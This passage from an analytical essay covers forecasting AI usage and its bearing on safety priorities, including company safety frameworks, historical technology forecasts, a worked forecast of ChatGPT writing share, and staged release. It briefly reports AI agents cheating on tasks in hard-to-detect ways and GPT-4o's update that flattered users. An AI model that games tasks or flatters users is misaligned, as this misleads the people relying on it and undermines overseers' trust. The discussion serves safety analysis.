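Usage records cannot settle how to rank the two uses. Even if the first row is correct, there is a 99% chance that the records will contain about 100 small harms from everyday advice and none from the rare use, so ranking the two by recorded harm would put them in the wrong order. But anyone free to choose the severity of a remote danger can make it outweigh everything else. Karnofsky was wary of this in 2012, when he rejected the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of the Singularity Institute being right would justify a donation.

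The value of working on a risk also depends on how much the work can reduce it. If a research team could prevent half of the small harms, it would prevent 50 units of harm. If the same team could reduce the chance of the large harm by only a fiftieth, it would prevent 20. The team should then probably work on everyday advice, even though the other risk is ten times as large. OpenAI says it weighs each risk by its impact and by how much the company can affect it today. This is the right principle, but OpenAI does not publish the numbers.

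AISI combines the two considerations in its warning that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays the same, because more capable agents may find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a similar argument for taking small cheats seriously. Here a common, minor harm is useful evidence about a rare, severe one, so both sides of the dispute have reason to want the same test.

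### What company safety frameworks track

The large AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions each ability would require. These lists are a good place to check whether safety priorities followed the uses people imagined for AI.

| Framework | Main risks tracked |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy |
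| Anthropic, October 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical threats; hacking; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; hacking; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control |

None of these entries corresponds to a leading use of chat assistants, such as health advice, tutoring or companionship. But the companies did not choose the entries by forecasting what most people would do, so it would be unfair to call them failed forecasts. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be either sudden or impossible to remedy.

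That definition works well for a virus but less well for harm spread thinly over many users. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning. If ChatGPT's answers gravely harmed one in a thousand of them, the total would reach thousands within two weeks, with no single event for anyone to notice. Nobody has shown that the rate is anywhere near that high. The example only shows that harm can be both common and severe when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

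The most revealing change came on 15 April 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracked. It had tracked persuasion since 2023, and in 2024 this was the only category in which GPT-4o reached "medium" risk. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its usage policies, its rules for how models behave and its investigations of influence operations. On 25 April it finished releasing the update that made GPT-4o more flattering.

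OpenAI's old persuasion category would probably not have caught the problem with GPT-4o, which was that it praised what people already thought. The company's persuasion tests measured whether a model could change people's minds, for instance by comparing the model's arguments with those that people had posted in an online debating forum. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, so two companies with access to much the same evidence reached opposite conclusions about whether it belongs among the severe risks.

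In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance, along with mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the routine safety tests for every new model. It already tested for suicide and self-harm. Routine tests suit a common harm better than the framework does, because a developer can measure the rate of bad answers, compare it with the previous model's and delay a release if the rate rises. But OpenAI took this step nearly three years after it released ChatGPT and 14 months after its own report had mentioned the problem, so the critics have a strong case about the tests for ordinary releases.

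Their case against the frameworks is weaker. The companies do not publish how they divide staff and money between severe and common harms, so the lists alone do not show that work on viruses or hacking took resources away from work on flattery. Gray Swan's tracker suggests that one organisation can work on both kinds of harm, since it tests how well models resist requests for help with biological and chemical weapons and also whether they use "dark patterns", the manipulative designs that websites use to keep customers from leaving.

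## How forecasts of use could be improved

People who built earlier technologies also misjudged how the public would use them. Three well-documented cases suggest where such forecasts tend to go wrong.

### The telephone, the phonograph and ARPANET

The sociologist Claude Fischer found that American telephone companies spent decades selling the telephone for business and for household errands such as ordering groceries. Many of their managers came from the telegraph industry and regarded chatting as a waste of the line. In 1909 a telephone manager in Seattle listened in on a sample of calls from a residential exchange, an early equivalent of today's usage studies. He classed 20% as orders to shops, 20% as calls from home to the caller's own business, 15% as social invitations and 30% as idle gossip. He wanted to reduce the last two categories, which together made up 45% of the calls. The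 industry did not seriously advertise the telephone for talking to friends and relatives until the 1920s.

In 1878 Thomas Edison published a list of ten uses for his phonograph, with dictating letters first and music fourth. Companies that leased the machine to offices did badly, but from 1889 coin-operated phonographs that played music were profitable in saloons.

ARPANET, the computer network that later grew into the internet, was meant to let researchers use one another's computers remotely. Lawrence Roberts, who planned it, wrote in 1967 that messages between people were a minor reason to build it. The programmer Ray Tomlinson sent the first email between two of its computers in 1971, and two years later email reportedly made up three quarters of the traffic. J.C.R. Licklider and Robert Taylor had made a better forecast in 1968, when they predicted that people would use computers mainly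 to communicate.

In each case, someone in charge already knew about the use that became important but gave it too little weight. The old lists of AI uses contain both kinds of mistake. They omit programming entirely, and they include medical advice but for the wrong customer.

Nobody knows how often a technology's main use turns out to be unplanned. Writers retell these three stories because they are surprising. Refrigerators, washing machines and passenger jets are used mostly as their makers intended. A forecaster should therefore take the planned use seriously but also assign some probability to other uses.

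### Inventors, users and unplanned uses

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that uses are harder to foresee than inventions because they depend on more than the invention. A new technology is usually crude at first, and people judge it by what it can do then. They also tend to see it as a substitute for something familiar. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to replace the telegraph where nobody could lay a wire, such as between ships, and did not have broadcasting in mind.

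Many uses also depend on another invention. Rosenberg's example is the laser, which lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's laboratory, at first did not want to patent because they saw no use for it in telephony. Lasers now carry most long-distance calls, but only because other people later developed glass fibre clear enough to transmit the light. An engineer with a working laser in 1960 could not have tested this use, because the fibre did not yet exist.

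Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, reported in 1976 that users, not manufacturers, had developed about 80% of the important improvements in four kinds of scientific instrument. In a later national survey, he and his colleagues found that about 6% of British adults had created or modified a product for their own use in the previous three years. Scientists who build instruments are unusually capable, so the 80% figure probably does not apply to most products. But even 6% of adults is far more people than any company employs to think of new uses.

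Codex use has grown fastest outside software development, and its users can create uses that OpenAI did not need to predict. They can write "skills", which are instructions for a complicated job that other people can reuse. An accountant, for example, might write one for checking expense claims. Johnston and colleagues report that 26.6% of Codex users use skills.

### From a list of uses to a forecast

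A forecaster can start by collecting possible uses from as many sources as they can find, including old forecasts, surveys of how people spend their time, and users' posts. Lists of work tasks, such as the 165 activities in OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), help but leave out private life.

The forecast also needs a share for uses that are not on the list. Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate how much a sample has missed:

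share of unseen kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ size of the sample

If a researcher sorts 1,000 requests into narrow kinds and 60 of those kinds appear only once, about 6% of the next requests will probably be of kinds the researcher has not yet seen. Forecasters should reserve at least this share for unforeseen uses, and more when forecasting several years ahead, because the estimate assumes that people and products stay the same.

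Forecasters could then ask five questions about each use. Is it cheap to try? Can the user easily check the result? Are mistakes tolerable? Do laws, employers and other companies permit it? Do people want it?

| Use | Cheap to try | Easy to check | Mistakes tolerable | Permitted | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software with an agent | Yes | Often, with tests | Usually, since people can undo changes | Yes | Yes |
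| Booking flights with an agent | Yes | Only by repeating much of the work | No | Some sites object | By some people |
| Driving a taxi | No | Yes | No | City by city | Yes |
| Advice about health | Yes | Seldom | Not always | OpenAI warned against some of it in 2023 | Very much |

The last row shows that these questions do not work as a checklist, because health advice does badly on three of them and yet enormous numbers of people seek it. A person with a worrying symptom at night can ask with little effort or expense, and may never learn that the answer was wrong. Ease of checking seems to matter more when an agent acts for someone than when it only gives advice. Any set of questions can be made to fit cases whose outcome is known, so these five need to be tested on uses that are not yet common.

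Early users can then show what is missing from the list. Von Hippel recommends studying "lead users", who have a need before most people do and would gain a lot from a solution. In a study at the manufacturer 3M, product ideas developed with lead users had forecast sales about eight times those of other ideas, although the forecasts were the company's own. But early users are a poor guide to how common each use will be. Anthropic's first customers, for example, used Claude for technical work more than later ones did. A forecaster should therefore study early users to find uses, then estimate separately how many other people have the same needs.

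A forecast of shares also has to name its unit, data source and date. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* shows again how much the unit matters. Visits to ChatGPT's website had been roughly flat since September 2025, while people were using AI apps much more intensely.

### A forecast for September 2027

The share of ChatGPT messages that ask for help with writing is a good figure for forecasters to practice on, because OpenAI publishes it regularly. Rijo reports that in version 3.0 of OpenAI's Signals data, the share fell from 34.1% in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026.

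A straight line through percentages can give impossible results. Technical help fell from 13.5% to 4.6% over the same 26 months, and at that pace it would be below zero by the end of 2027. Forecasters can avoid this by converting each share p to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

However far a line in log-odds runs, it always converts back to a share between 0 and 100%. For writing:

July 2024: ln(0.341 ÷ 0.659) = −0.66

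September 2026: ln(0.214 ÷ 0.786) = −1.30

The change is −0.64 in 26 months, or about −0.30 a year. Extending it by a year gives −1.60, which converts back to a share as follows:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.60) = 0.168, or 16.8%

This is only a starting point, because writing's share of use did not necessarily fall at a steady pace. The 2025 study of ChatGPT found that it fell from 36% to 24% in the year to July 2025. Those figures do not exactly match the newer ones, but a fall of 12 percentage points in one year, compared with 12.7 points over 26 months in the newer data, suggests that most of the decline came early. A forecaster should check this in the newer release's monthly files. The table shows writing's share in September 2027 under different assumptions.

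| Writing's share | Change in log-odds over the year | September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls twice as fast as the average | −0.59 | 13.1% |
| Falls at the average pace | −0.30 | 16.8% |
| Falls half as fast | −0.15 | 19.0% |
| Stays the same | 0 | 21.4% |
| Recovers at half the pace of its fall | +0.15 | 24.0% |

A reasonable forecast would be 19%, with an 80% chance that the result lies between 13% and 24%. The lower end would nearly repeat the fast decline in the 2025 study, and the upper end allows for a partial recovery. The width of the range is a judgement about people and products. Sampling error adds almost nothing to it, because with a million messages a month the standard error of a 21.4% share is only about 0.04 points.

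Anyone forecasting the whole mix of uses has to check that the shares add up to 100%. Extending the trends for writing, practical guidance, multimedia, technical help and everything else separately gives a total of 109%, partly because multimedia would nearly double from 8.8% to 16.5%. Dividing every share by 1.09 would bring the total to 100% and lower the trend forecast for writing to about 15%, but it would not show which trend is most likely to slow.

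The forecaster should then write down how to settle the result. One possible rule is:

- Use OpenAI's share for "Writing" among all messages in its worldwide sample of adults on individual plans in September 2027.
- Take it from the first Signals release that includes that month.
- Look up September 2026 in the same release. If OpenAI has revised it by more than one point from 21.4%, score the change in log-odds between the two months instead of the share.
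- Cancel the forecast if OpenAI changes its definition of writing or publishes no figure by June 2028.

The third line matters because revisions have already changed answers. According to Rijo, version 3.0 raised the monthly sample from 300,000 to a million messages and revised earlier months. The answer to whether most ChatGPT messages in mid-2024 were unrelated to work would have been "yes" based on the 2025 study (53% in June) but "no" based on version 3.0 (48.4% in July).

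The sampling method can also change a use's measured share. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the 2025 study picked conversations at random and then one message from each, whereas Signals picks messages directly. Suppose there are ten conversations, one a tutoring session of 41 messages and nine with a single message each. On average, tutoring would make up 10% of the sample under the 2025 study's method and 82% under the Signals method.

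A product launch could upset the forecast even if nobody changed how they write, just as OpenAI saw multimedia's share rise after launching an image generator. Suppose writing is heading for exactly 19% when OpenAI releases a popular video tool, which adds 25 messages for every 100 that people already send:

19 ÷ 125 = 15.2%

That is still within the range. But OpenAI might instead move writing into a separate program that Signals does not cover. If half of the writing messages left, the share would be:

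9.5 ÷ 90.5 = 10.5%

Something similar has probably happened to technical help, which OpenAI thinks is moving to Codex. If a forecaster gives such a move a 15% chance, more than a tenth of the probability lies below 13%, so the 80% range must start at about 10%. The forecaster could instead specify that the forecast is void if OpenAI moves writing elsewhere. That would make scoring fairer but the forecast less useful to anyone planning for the launch.

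After September 2027, the forecaster can score the forecast, look for the cause of any error and make the next forecast. One result is weak evidence about the method. If someone makes twenty forecasts with 80% ranges, about sixteen of the ranges should contain the outcome, and if only ten do, the forecaster should use wider ranges.

### What has helped forecasters

In a 2013 study, Shannon Fye and colleagues compared hundreds of past technology forecasts with what happened. Forecasts made with quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. However, more of the events that experts predicted eventually happened, which suggests that expert opinion is better for predicting whether something will happen, while trends are better for predicting when. This supports asking people which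 uses will appear and using data to forecast each use's share. But Fye and colleagues scored forecasts about technologies, and usage shares may behave differently.

The largest experiments on forecasting skill concern world politics. In tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, about an hour of training in probability improved people's accuracy, measured by Brier score, by roughly a tenth. Working in teams also helped. Most of the questions had a clear answer and a deadline within a year, so the training may help less with ten-year forecasts of what people will use AI for.

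Forecasters have found AI harder to forecast. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. A forecaster who considered every value in a question's allowed range equally likely would score 0. Metaculus averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site, even though the tournament offered prize money.

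Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies. Prieto notes that this is consistent with AI's effects on the world lagging behind its test scores, but doubts that some of the measures have much to do with AI progress. The list of the world's fastest supercomputers, for example, mostly reflects machines built for scientific simulations.

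Forecasts made about two years ahead were not clearly worse than those made less than a year ahead. This differs from what Fye and colleagues found, perhaps because the tournament covered a much narrower span of time. Forecasts were also no more accurate on questions with more forecasters, but every question had at least 25, and adding more beyond that may help little. None of the questions were about what people would use AI for, so the tournament is evidence only about forecasts of capabilities, investment and research activity.

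Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament similarly underestimated AI capabilities. AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, gave 2.3%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so a good record on political questions evidently did not keep people from underestimating AI.

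The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in 2025, comes closer to forecasting use. It regularly surveys several hundred specialists. Their median forecasts for 2030 were that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours, up from about 4% in late 2024; that driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips; and that 15% of adults would use AI daily for companionship or emotional support. Each question specifies a unit and a date. The companionship question also specifies a frequency, which matters because Kirk and colleagues found that twice as many British adults used AI this way weekly as daily. But these forecasts cover adoption, not each purpose's share of all AI use, and it is too early to score them.

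Test scores may help a little with forecasts of use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared gains on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, with changes in business customers' use of the company's most advanced models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), departments tended to shift to those models faster if scores on their tasks had improved more, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. The test gains would account for only about 12% (0.34²) of the variation in how fast use grew. With so few departments, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7. The result also concerns people's choice of model rather than the tasks they gave it.

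There seems to be no large, scored collection of forecasts about what people use AI for yet, so the case for the procedure rests on evidence from related fields. People who use the procedure could improve it most by publishing forecasts that others can score.

### Safety planning without a forecast

A company that can't predict how people will use its product can release it to a small group, watch what they do, and widen access only if the results are acceptable. OpenAI tried a version of this with GPT-2. For a chat assistant, monitoring should look for new uses as well as known kinds of harm. The company might commit to testing how well the model gives a particular kind of help once 1% of users ask for it in a month. Under that rule, OpenAI would have tested deeply personal advice long before its 2025 update made the model flatter users. The threshold should count people as well as messages,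 because many people use chat assistants for companionship even though it accounts for few messages.

Small trials are good at finding common problems and poor at finding rare ones. If a trial with n users produces no case of serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases:

(1 − 3/n)^n ≈ e^−3 ≈ 0.05

A trial with 10,000 users and no serious harm is compatible with a rate of harm as high as 3 in 10,000. Among 800 million users, that would be 240,000 people. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, the trial would need 3 million users and a reliable way to notice every case. It also has to last long enough for uses to develop, since OpenAI found that people keep trying new kinds of task for months after they sign up.

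Companies could learn about rare harms faster by sharing reports of incidents. They could follow the example of aviation, where American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able since 1976 to report mistakes and near misses to NASA instead of the regulator that might punish them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection started in 2020, relies largely on press reports, so it misses most harms that happen in private. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law is about catastrophic risks and would not cover most bad advice.

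Incident reports are much more useful alongside usage data. Suppose tutoring leads to 50 incidents in a billion conversations, and legal advice leads to 10 in a million. Tutoring has five times as many incidents, but legal advice is 200 times as risky per conversation.

Some safeguards work whatever people use a system for. An assistant can respond properly to signs of suicidal intent in a homework session as well as in a companion app. An agent can ask before deleting a file or spending money, whether it is managing a shop or planning a wedding. These safeguards do not require a forecast of which uses will dominate, although somebody still has to foresee the danger. They can also produce many false alarms. At ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, a detector that wrongly flagged one message in a thousand would interrupt users 2.6 million times a day.

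A serious objection to staged release is that the company learns from harm that has already happened to someone. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. While a technology is new and easy to change, people do not know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it has become hard to change. Small stages reduce the number of people harmed, but they do not help if a single use could be catastrophic. If a model might help someone make a dangerous virus, the sensible course is to test what it can do before anyone outside the company has access. That requires forecasting or directly measuring the model's capabilities, rather than forecasting its use. Staging also helps little once a company publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

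Another objection is that the companies control the evidence. In the report that introduced Signals, OpenAI (2026) described credible measurement as part of "public infrastructure" and promised quarterly updates. But OpenAI chooses the categories, the sample and the release dates, and could stop publishing at any time. It also has good reason to withhold some details, because data on small groups and raw messages could identify people. Competition adds to the problem, because it can discourage a company from acting on a worrying pattern in a trial while its rivals are releasing new products.

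Outsiders can collect some evidence themselves. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) uses discussions from cybercrime forums held by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which licenses them to academic researchers. A computer model sorted the threads into 122 topics, of which 11 concerned AI. Threads about jailbreaks and WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, did not increase until a few months after ChatGPT's release. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) uses Reddit posts to study ChatGPT's effects on society. People who post are not typical users, and criminals may boast, but no AI company decides what these researchers can see.

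Volunteers can also donate their conversations, as they did for the Rutgers study, though people with something to hide will seldom take part. A regulator could get better data, without reading private messages, by requiring companies to run the same questions on their logs every quarter and return only the totals. An independent auditor would need to check the counting software, because a company could hide users' distress by labeling it "small talk", even if its totals were accurate.
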